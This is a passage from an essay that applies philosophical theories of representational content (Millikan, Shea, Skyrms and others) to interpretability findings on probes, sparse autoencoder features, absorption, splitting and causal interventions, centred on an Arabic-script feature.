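The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think that no way of choosing among correlations would be enough to give a state content. They accept that animals have inner states that track conditions in the world and have the biological function of guiding behaviour. But they hold that covariation isn't content, even when combined with such a function. A state with content can be true or false, and it represents its object in a particular way, as when someone thinks of Venus as the morning star rather than the evening star.

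Mann and Pain agree that covariation is not content. They also concede that this objection applies to some theories, including one of Dretske's, that try to build content from correlation plus function. They reply that Millikan's theory starts instead from a sender and a receiver that have adapted to each other, such as a frog's visual system and the system that controls its tongue. The receiver's function determines which state of affairs a signal is *supposed* to correspond to, and this is the signal's truth condition. If the frog snaps at a shadow, the signal was false, and its falsity explains why the frog caught nothing. Smoke can't be false in this way, because nothing produces it for a receiver to use.

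Mann and Pain reject the demand that a state represent its object in a particular way, because Millikan explains how people can fail to realise that two thoughts are about the same thing without relying on that demand. They also suspect that the rest of the dispute is partly verbal. Hutto and Myin seem to accept the same account of how the frog works, but don't call the result truth.

Their reply shows how a state could be false, but only if function picks out a definite state of affairs. They discuss a case from the philosopher John Haugeland in which this is hard. Most of the poisonous butterflies in some birds' environment are yellow, and the birds avoid yellow butterflies. They react the same way to a certain pattern of red and green stripes, although butterflies with that pattern are generally edible. Haugeland argues that the species as a whole can't be mistaking stripes for yellow,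 because nothing makes yellow the target except what normally triggers the reaction. Mann and Pain answer that whatever else he requires for genuine error might itself depend on functions. Shea and Millikan could answer more directly. If the reaction helps birds by keeping them from eating poison, the state represents poison, and rejecting an edible striped butterfly is an error even if every bird does it.

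### Probes that learn random labels

Machine learning researchers have run into the problem of too many contents in their own experiments. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, created a meaningless property on purpose. They gave each English word one of 45 part-of-speech labels at random, and the word kept that label wherever it occurred. A probe could learn these labels only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They trained probes on activations from the first layer of ELMo, with these results in percent:

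| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity, and argue that a probe with low selectivity reveals little about the network. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, at 96.6 percent, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents such control tasks as a baseline for probes.

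Hewitt and Liang asked whether a successful probe shows that the activations encode a property or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues called this a false dichotomy, because the two do not differ in terms of information. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption that success on random labels reflects only the probe. Accuracy on the random labels fell substantially when a model with random weights replaced the trained one, so it must depend on the activations too.

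Both replies support the philosophical charge. The activations identify the word, so they carry information about its random label and about any other label someone might assign to words. Selectivity helps separate regular properties from arbitrary ones, but it wouldn't help a researcher choose between "French" and "non-English", because both are regular.

### Explainable features in untrained networks

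Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the network instead of the labels. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some models were fully trained, some had their weights from before training, and others had new random weights similar in size to the trained ones. As a further control, they gave the trained model a different random vector each time a word occurred, so that no word had a stable input.

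For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and had another language model describe each one from examples of text that activated it. That model then used its description to judge whether marked words in new examples activated the feature. Scores for the trained and random networks were often similar, especially in the larger models, while the control with unstable inputs scored close to chance.

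Most features in random networks responded to one word or a few, such as "trainers" or "papers", at every depth, while later layers of trained networks had more features that responded to many different words with something in common. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores don't show that a network has learned anything interesting. They don't deny that autoencoders may find more in trained networks.

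In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised the autoencoder, either by fixing some of its parts at random values or by keeping its directions close to random starting points. On Gemma 2 2B, these versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal autoencoders. On a test of editing specific facts, they scored 0.73, against 0.72. Keeping directions close to random starting points still left some room for learning, because the required cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a component at right angles to the starting direction that is 60 percent of the new direction's length.

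They also tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. The fourth recovered 43 percent.

These experiments bear mainly on the complaint about carriers. A feature in a random network that responds to "trainers" carries information about that word, and its label is correct. But on Shea's theory the feature has no content, because training has not given the network a task. The experiments are weaker evidence that a signal has too many contents, since a feature that responds to one word is easier to label than one that responds to most kinds of French text.

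### Maps that fit any algorithm

Researchers also test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. They run the network on two inputs, copy part of the activations from one run into the other, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would if they copied the corresponding variable. Because a variable may be spread over many neurons, they first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that transforms the activations so that the variable occupies specific coordinates.

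Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it. The main further assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, that each layer can lead to every output, and that the network is large enough to contain the algorithm.

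They also trained such maps on Pythia models. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the algorithm had one variable for the order of the names. With a complex nonlinear map, the algorithm matched even models with random weights almost perfectly, although these models can't do the task. Linear maps came close only when the model was fully trained.

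The nonlinear map failed on names absent from its own training data, so it had partly memorised its examples. In a smaller network trained to compare pairs of inputs, one of the three algorithms stayed at about 50 percent with every kind of map. The proof guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it or that it will work on new inputs.

The theorem concerns algorithms, not probabilities, but it resembles the argument from constructed conditions. A researcher can define any condition in the argument and any variable in the theorem, so finding a match is unsurprising in both cases. The theorem doesn't show that a given direction carries information about everything.

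*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the theorem to older philosophical arguments that almost any physical system performs every computation. The paper accepts that a network may implement an algorithm in this minimal sense, because the map lets a researcher control the network as the algorithm predicts. But the algorithm explains little unless it also predicts behaviour on new inputs or after further training. For example, if a child learns to compare shapes and faces by judging sameness, we expect the child to be able to compare arrows too. Shea similarly holds that the basic information relation is common, and that its role in explanation determines which instances matter.

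Restricting researchers to linear maps doesn't remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) made a language model appear to choose plural verbs for women and singular verbs for men, which English speakers don't do. One direction in the activations separated sentences about women from sentences about men, and an unrelated direction controlled whether the next verb was plural. Their linear map joined the two directions, so copying activations from a sentence about a woman pushed the verb towards the plural.

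They found the same pattern in a case that a researcher might take seriously. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. A linear map seemed to find this "carry" variable in Llama 3.1 8B, since copying the variable's value from a sum with no carry could change the answer from 91 to 81. But removing the two dimensions that the map used lowered the model's accuracy on such sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. The paper acknowledges that other parts of the network may have compensated for the loss. If they did not, the model adds correctly without using these dimensions, and under Shea's theory they would not represent the carry.

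## What measurements and interventions show about real features

The counts for the French-text feature are exact because the feature is invented. With a real feature, researchers must estimate such counts from samples of text, but they can also switch the feature off and see how the network's predictions change.

### An Arabic-script feature

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) published one of the first detailed studies of single features, *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained sparse autoencoders on a very small one-layer language model and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features. One of these is active mainly on Arabic script, which Arabic, Farsi and Urdu share. They chose this feature partly because a computer can easily recognise the script, so it is a more favourable case than a typical feature.

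They gave each string of text s the score

log [ P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) ],

which compares the string's probability in Arabic-script text with its probability in all text. This is Skyrms's log-ratio turned round, with the string as the signal and the script as the state, although Bricken and colleagues call it a log-likelihood ratio.

The score measures what a string indicates about its script. To find out what the feature indicates, they compared its activity with the score. The last column of the table follows from the shares they report:

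| Tokens counted | Share in Arabic script | Log-ratio measure for Arabic script, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| All training tokens | 0.13% | 0 |
| Feature barely active | 25% | 7.6 |
| Feature active at any strength | 81% | 9.3 |
| Activation above 5 | 98% | 9.6 |

Even when the feature is at its weakest activity, a token is about 190 times as likely to be Arabic script, yet three-quarters of the tokens at that level do not count as Arabic script. Some of them may be punctuation inside Arabic sentences, because the score counts characters shared by several scripts as non-Arabic. With a threshold of 5, the feature is a nearly pure signal of Arabic script, but raising the threshold can only increase the amount of Arabic script it misses.

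The feature is inactive on some Arabic text. In a random sample of text, it was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", and each time another feature specific to Arabic script was active. The tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens. The feature is typically active only on the last token, while a third feature is active on the first.

Across 40 million tokens, the feature's activity had a correlation of 0.74 with the score. If we treat the score as a yes-or-no test for the script, this figure limits how much the feature can miss. Let X be the feature's activity on a token, which is never negative, and let Y be 1 for Arabic script and 0 otherwise. Because the feature and the script are both rare,

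correlation² ≈ E[XY]² / (E[X²] × P(Y = 1)) ≤ P(active and Arabic script) / P(Arabic script).

The second step applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the tokens where X and Y are both positive. The right side is the share of Arabic-script tokens on which the feature is active, so this share is at least 0.74², or about 55 percent. This lower bound is inferred from the published correlation, and the true share may be much higher.

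### Features that fail to fire

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for similar gaps in thousands of features. For each feature, they showed a language model examples of text that activated it and had the model write ten similar texts. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of these new texts that activated it. They didn't generate the texts from a verbal label because texts based on a wrong label might not activate the feature.

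The study found 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability in an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Flaws in the new texts do not seem to explain these low sensitivities. When human judges compared texts that had failed to activate a feature with its real examples, they rated 79 percent "indistinguishable", against 83 percent for further real examples.

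Poor sensitivity affected about 6 percent of the interpretable features. The proportion could be higher among rare features, which Tian and colleagues had to leave out. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger autoencoders, falling from between 0.92 and 0.94 in those with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million.

A feature with low sensitivity can still have a definite content when it is active. If a feature for harmful requests responds to only a fifth of them, its activity may be excellent evidence that a request is harmful, but its inactivity is almost no evidence that a request is harmless. High sensitivity doesn't confirm a broad label, because a feature for Arabic script other than "al-" could still pass this test perfectly. The new texts imitate only the examples that activated it.

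#### Absorption

Some gaps in a feature's firing have a known cause, called feature absorption. Suppose an autoencoder has a feature for mathematics and a narrower one for algebra. With absorption, the mathematics feature stops firing on algebra because the algebra feature fires instead.

Training favors absorption because it reduces the penalty on the total size of the coefficients. Suppose the network represents mathematics by a direction m and algebra by a direction a, both of length 1 and at right angles, so its activation on algebra text is m + a. An autoencoder with one column for each direction needs two coefficients of 1 to rebuild this activation, for a penalty of 2. If it instead has a column pointing along m + a, it needs only one coefficient of √2, or about 1.41. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that, for any broad feature and narrower feature of this kind, reconstruction stays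 perfect at every degree of absorption while the penalty falls as absorption increases.

Researchers usually measure absorption with the first letters of words. As *Tree SAE* (2026) explains, they train a probe to find the direction for a letter, select the features that best detect that letter, and count the words those features miss.

Absorption could change the content of the French-text feature in the invented corpus. If a feature for French legal text were active instead of it on the 900 French legal tokens, the French-text feature would be active on 9,100 tokens, 7,100 of them French. The probability of French given the French-text feature would barely fall, from 0.80 to 0.78. But the probability of French legal text given that feature would fall to zero, so on Skyrms's account the feature would have the propositional content "not French legal text".

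That content would belong to the autoencoder's coefficient and not necessarily to the direction. In the algebra example, the coefficient for mathematics is zero, but the activation still extends just as far along the mathematics direction, so a later layer sensitive to that direction would respond as usual. A theory that bases content on use could therefore assign the direction the content "mathematics", while a count of when the coefficient is active would suggest "mathematics other than algebra". The failure on "al-" also looks like absorption, which would make it a fact about the dictionary and not about how the network handles Arabic.

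#### Splitting

The size of the dictionary also affects which features a researcher finds. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, when their dictionary had 512 features. When it had 4,096, they found three: one that responded more to letters, one that responded more to digits, and one that responded to strings that encode ordinary text.

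In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes by moving columns from a larger one into a smaller one. Some columns improved reconstruction by adding information the smaller dictionary lacked. Others covered what it already had, either by dividing its features or by combining them. For example, a small dictionary might have three columns for colours and three for shapes, while a larger one has nine for combinations such as "blue square". They also trained autoencoders on the columns of other autoencoders, and found that a feature for Einstein broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective.

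Splitting means that we can't list what a network represents just by labelling the columns of one dictionary, because another dictionary could describe the same activations with different columns. It doesn't show that any one column has several contents, since "blue square" is as definite as "blue". The data also don't always determine how to divide activations into features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, an autoencoder that learns only by reconstruction can't reliably separate them without further assumptions.

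### Harding's three criteria

None of these measurements establishes whether the network uses the information. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for deciding whether a pattern of activations represents a property, such as a word's part of speech:

- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses this information to perform its task.
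- *Misrepresentation*: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding gives each criterion a test. Activations carry information about a property if a probe can predict it on text the probe was not trained on. To test for use, a researcher changes an activation so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about the property, while probes for other properties keep roughly the same predictions. The system counts as using the information only if its output then gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model must choose the verb after "the man with the children". If removing information about singular and plural changes its probabilities for "is" and "are" from 99 and 1 percent to 50 and 50, the model was using that information. If it starts predicting "was" instead, the experiment has disturbed something else.

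The test for misrepresentation starts with an error in the model's output. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and we suspect that its activation represents "waltzes" as a verb. We change the activation so that the probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word.

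This last test can detect errors that a measure of information alone can't. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone wearing prism glasses, who at first reaches to the left for an object on the right. The person's visual states depend on the scene as closely as anyone else's, so a measure of statistical dependence doesn't detect the mistake. *Representation in large language models* leaves misrepresentation out of its criteria, on the grounds that representing or misrepresenting something doesn't by itself explain success or failure. That is a reason not to rely on misrepresentation alone, but a theory that omits it can't explain what it would mean for BERT to get "waltzes" wrong.

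Harding bases the criteria partly on Shea's theory and argues that a successful probe demonstrates exploitable information because it works on new cases. This standard seems too weak, because an accidental link between French and one website's page layout could hold in new documents from the same corpus but fail everywhere else.

Harding also accepts that the criteria don't always determine what activations represent. If two properties are so closely correlated that nobody can change the information about one without changing the information about the other, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

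### Switching features off and turning them up

In practice, researchers can only approximate Harding's test for use. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a method by Elazar and colleagues, who used a probe to find the direction for a property, removed that direction and measured how much worse the model performed. Harding points out that such methods can also affect information about other properties, and that a nonlinear probe may still recover the property after the direction is removed. So a drop in performance might be due to something else, and a network that shows no drop might be getting the information in another way.

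Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic-script feature to zero. In one short passage, this made the model worse at predicting every token in Arabic script, but better at predicting the full stop. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value. The model then produced text that fitted the Arabic-script label. These effects are good evidence that the feature matters to the model's computation, because the autoencoder learned only from activations, not from their effects on the output.

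*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that suppressing the features for one language in Llama 3.2 1B mainly harmed the model's predictions in that language. Amplifying them had little effect on predictions in that language but could badly disrupt predictions in others. It could also shift the model's writing towards the chosen language, sometimes reducing its quality. Suppressing a feature that marked text as non-English should harm predictions in many languages at once, so the result favours labels like "French" over "non-English", at least for features that behave this way.

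#### Readable but unused

Other directions are easy to decode but seem to have no effect on behaviour. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models that handle both images and text. In Chameleon-7B, a probe that used only the position along a single vision–language direction worked across a wide range of early layers, including layer 5, where intervening along that direction had its largest effect. In BAGEL's understanding component, a probe could also decode the property in some layers, but intervening along a single direction did not affect behaviour.

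*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds the same kind of mismatch among autoencoder features. It ranks the features by how heavily a probe relies on each one, and separately by how much a small change to each would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Many features that the probe relied on heavily had little influence on the answer, though a smaller group influenced both the probe and the answer.

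The BAGEL result counts against the direction tested, but it doesn't show that the model makes no use of the property, which could be spread over several directions. A direction can also fail such a test because the autoencoder is poor. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), up to 77 percent of the features that a poor autoencoder seemed to recover had no causal effect, compared with 9 percent for an excellent one. Some features in that study were easy to steer with but impossible to monitor by their coefficients, so successful steering doesn't prove that a coefficient is a good signal.

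Interpreting an effect also requires a comparison, since disturbing a network in almost any way can change its output. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) counts a feature as causal for one of the model's outputs only if its effect is specific to the concept in question and larger than that of other features that are active about equally often. It also distinguishes removing a feature, which tests whether the output depends on it, from writing the feature into an activation, which tests whether it can steer the output.

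A feature may have different effects in different contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) borrows a distinction from programming between a value, which is a piece of data, and a pointer, which indicates where to find data. A value-like feature should have similar effects wherever it is active, while the effects of a pointer-like feature would depend on the surrounding text. A researcher who tested a pointer-like feature in only one context could easily mislabel it.

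### What removal leaves open

Shea's evidential test compares rival labels for a feature by how much performance would change if the feature correlated more or less strongly with what each label describes. Setting the feature to zero is much less selective, because it destroys all of these correlations at once. For example, setting the Arabic-script feature to zero would make predictions worse whether the feature represented Arabic script, Arabic script other than "al-", or the fact that the next token is in Arabic script.

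Harding's test for misrepresentation is closer to Shea's, since it changes an activation to match the true label and checks whether the output improves. But Harding tries to hold the other properties fixed, which is hard when properties are as closely related as these. A more practical way to apply Shea's test is to change the feature only on tokens where the rival labels disagree. For example, a researcher could switch on the Arabic-script feature wherever "al-" occurs. If predictions improved, that would favour "Arabic script" over the label that excludes "al-".

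Both tests can fail if the network has a backup feature. The other Arabic-script feature already fires on "al-", so switching this one on might add nothing or push the prediction too far. The researcher would have to repeat the experiment with the other feature switched off.

### Verdicts on the Arabic-script feature

The verdicts in the table are inferences from each theory and the published measurements, not conclusions that the theories' defenders have drawn.

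| Theory | Content when the feature is active | How definite | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | No information about the script, because 81 percent is not certainty | Not applicable | Finding a threshold above which a law guarantees Arabic script |
| Scarantino and Piccinini | Information about Arabic script and everything else it makes more probable | Not definite | Finding that Arabic script is no more common when the feature is active |
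| Scarantino's later theory | For Arabic script, a posterior of 0.81 and a log-ratio of 9.3 bits, with similar figures for every other state | Precise, but not a single label | Different background data or a different threshold |
| Skyrms | ⟨9.3, −2.4⟩ for "Arabic script" and "everything else" | Precise once someone lists the states | A different list, corpus or threshold |
| Usher | Probably something narrower than Arabic script | Definite, but fragile | Rates of activity for each language and prefix, and the purity of related features |
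| Eliasmith and Heemskerk | Arabic script, if the candidates are scripts | Definite for a given list of candidates | Higher mutual information with a rival on the list |
| Usable information | An amount for each label, but no content | Not definite | A different decoder changes the amounts |
| Millikan | "The next token is in Arabic script" | Fairly definite | Evidence that this correlation did not shape the output weights |
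| Shea | "The next token is in Arabic script", or something slightly narrower | Fairly definite | Editing the feature where the rival labels disagree |

On Usher's theory, small differences in the feature's activity would decide its content. The feature tends to miss "al-", so it is active more often on the rest of the script than on the script as a whole. His first condition therefore favours the narrower label, "Arabic script except 'al-'". If the feature were slightly more active on Urdu than on Arabic or Farsi, the condition would also favour "Urdu" over "Arabic script". His second condition could exclude "Arabic script". If more than 81 percent of the tokens that activate the feature for "al-" are in Arabic script, that feature makes the script more probable than the Arabic-script feature does. Rupert's theory would have a different problem, since a script is probably not a natural kind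 in his sense.

Millikan's theory requires the correlation to persist for a reason and, in its 2004 version, to have influenced how the network uses the feature. The effects of removing the feature suggest that the correlation did influence its use. Bricken and colleagues also trained a second model on the same data from a different random start, and found a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with this one's. The connection with Arabic script is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. When the feature is active on a token with no connection to Arabic script, it would carry no natural information about the script. A record of how the output weights developed during training would most directly test whether the correlation shaped them.

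For both Millikan and Shea, a feature's content depends on when using the feature leads to success. Here the measurements support content about the next token more than content about the text so far. At the full stop, the preceding text was in Arabic script but the next token was punctuation, and the feature made the prediction worse. A feature for DNA sequences in the same model provides similar evidence. It fires on the punctuation just before a sequence begins, and removing it worsens the prediction of what follows.

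Shea's treatment of ALCOVE suggested a defence of "the text is French", but that defence is weaker here because the small model has only one layer and its features act almost directly on the output. Bricken and colleagues note that one can describe any feature in this model either by what activates it or by what it makes the model predict. The Arabic script feature might therefore have what Shea calls directive content, such as "produce Arabic script", either in addition to descriptive content or instead of it.

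An even narrower label, "a new Arabic-script character comes next", may fit the feature better. The feature is usually active on the last token of a character, and some of the tokens it promotes most strongly often form the first half of an Arabic character. A researcher could test this label by switching the feature on in the middle of characters split across tokens, where the next token is still part of Arabic script but completes a character instead of beginning one. If predictions got worse, the narrower label would be the better candidate on Shea's theory.
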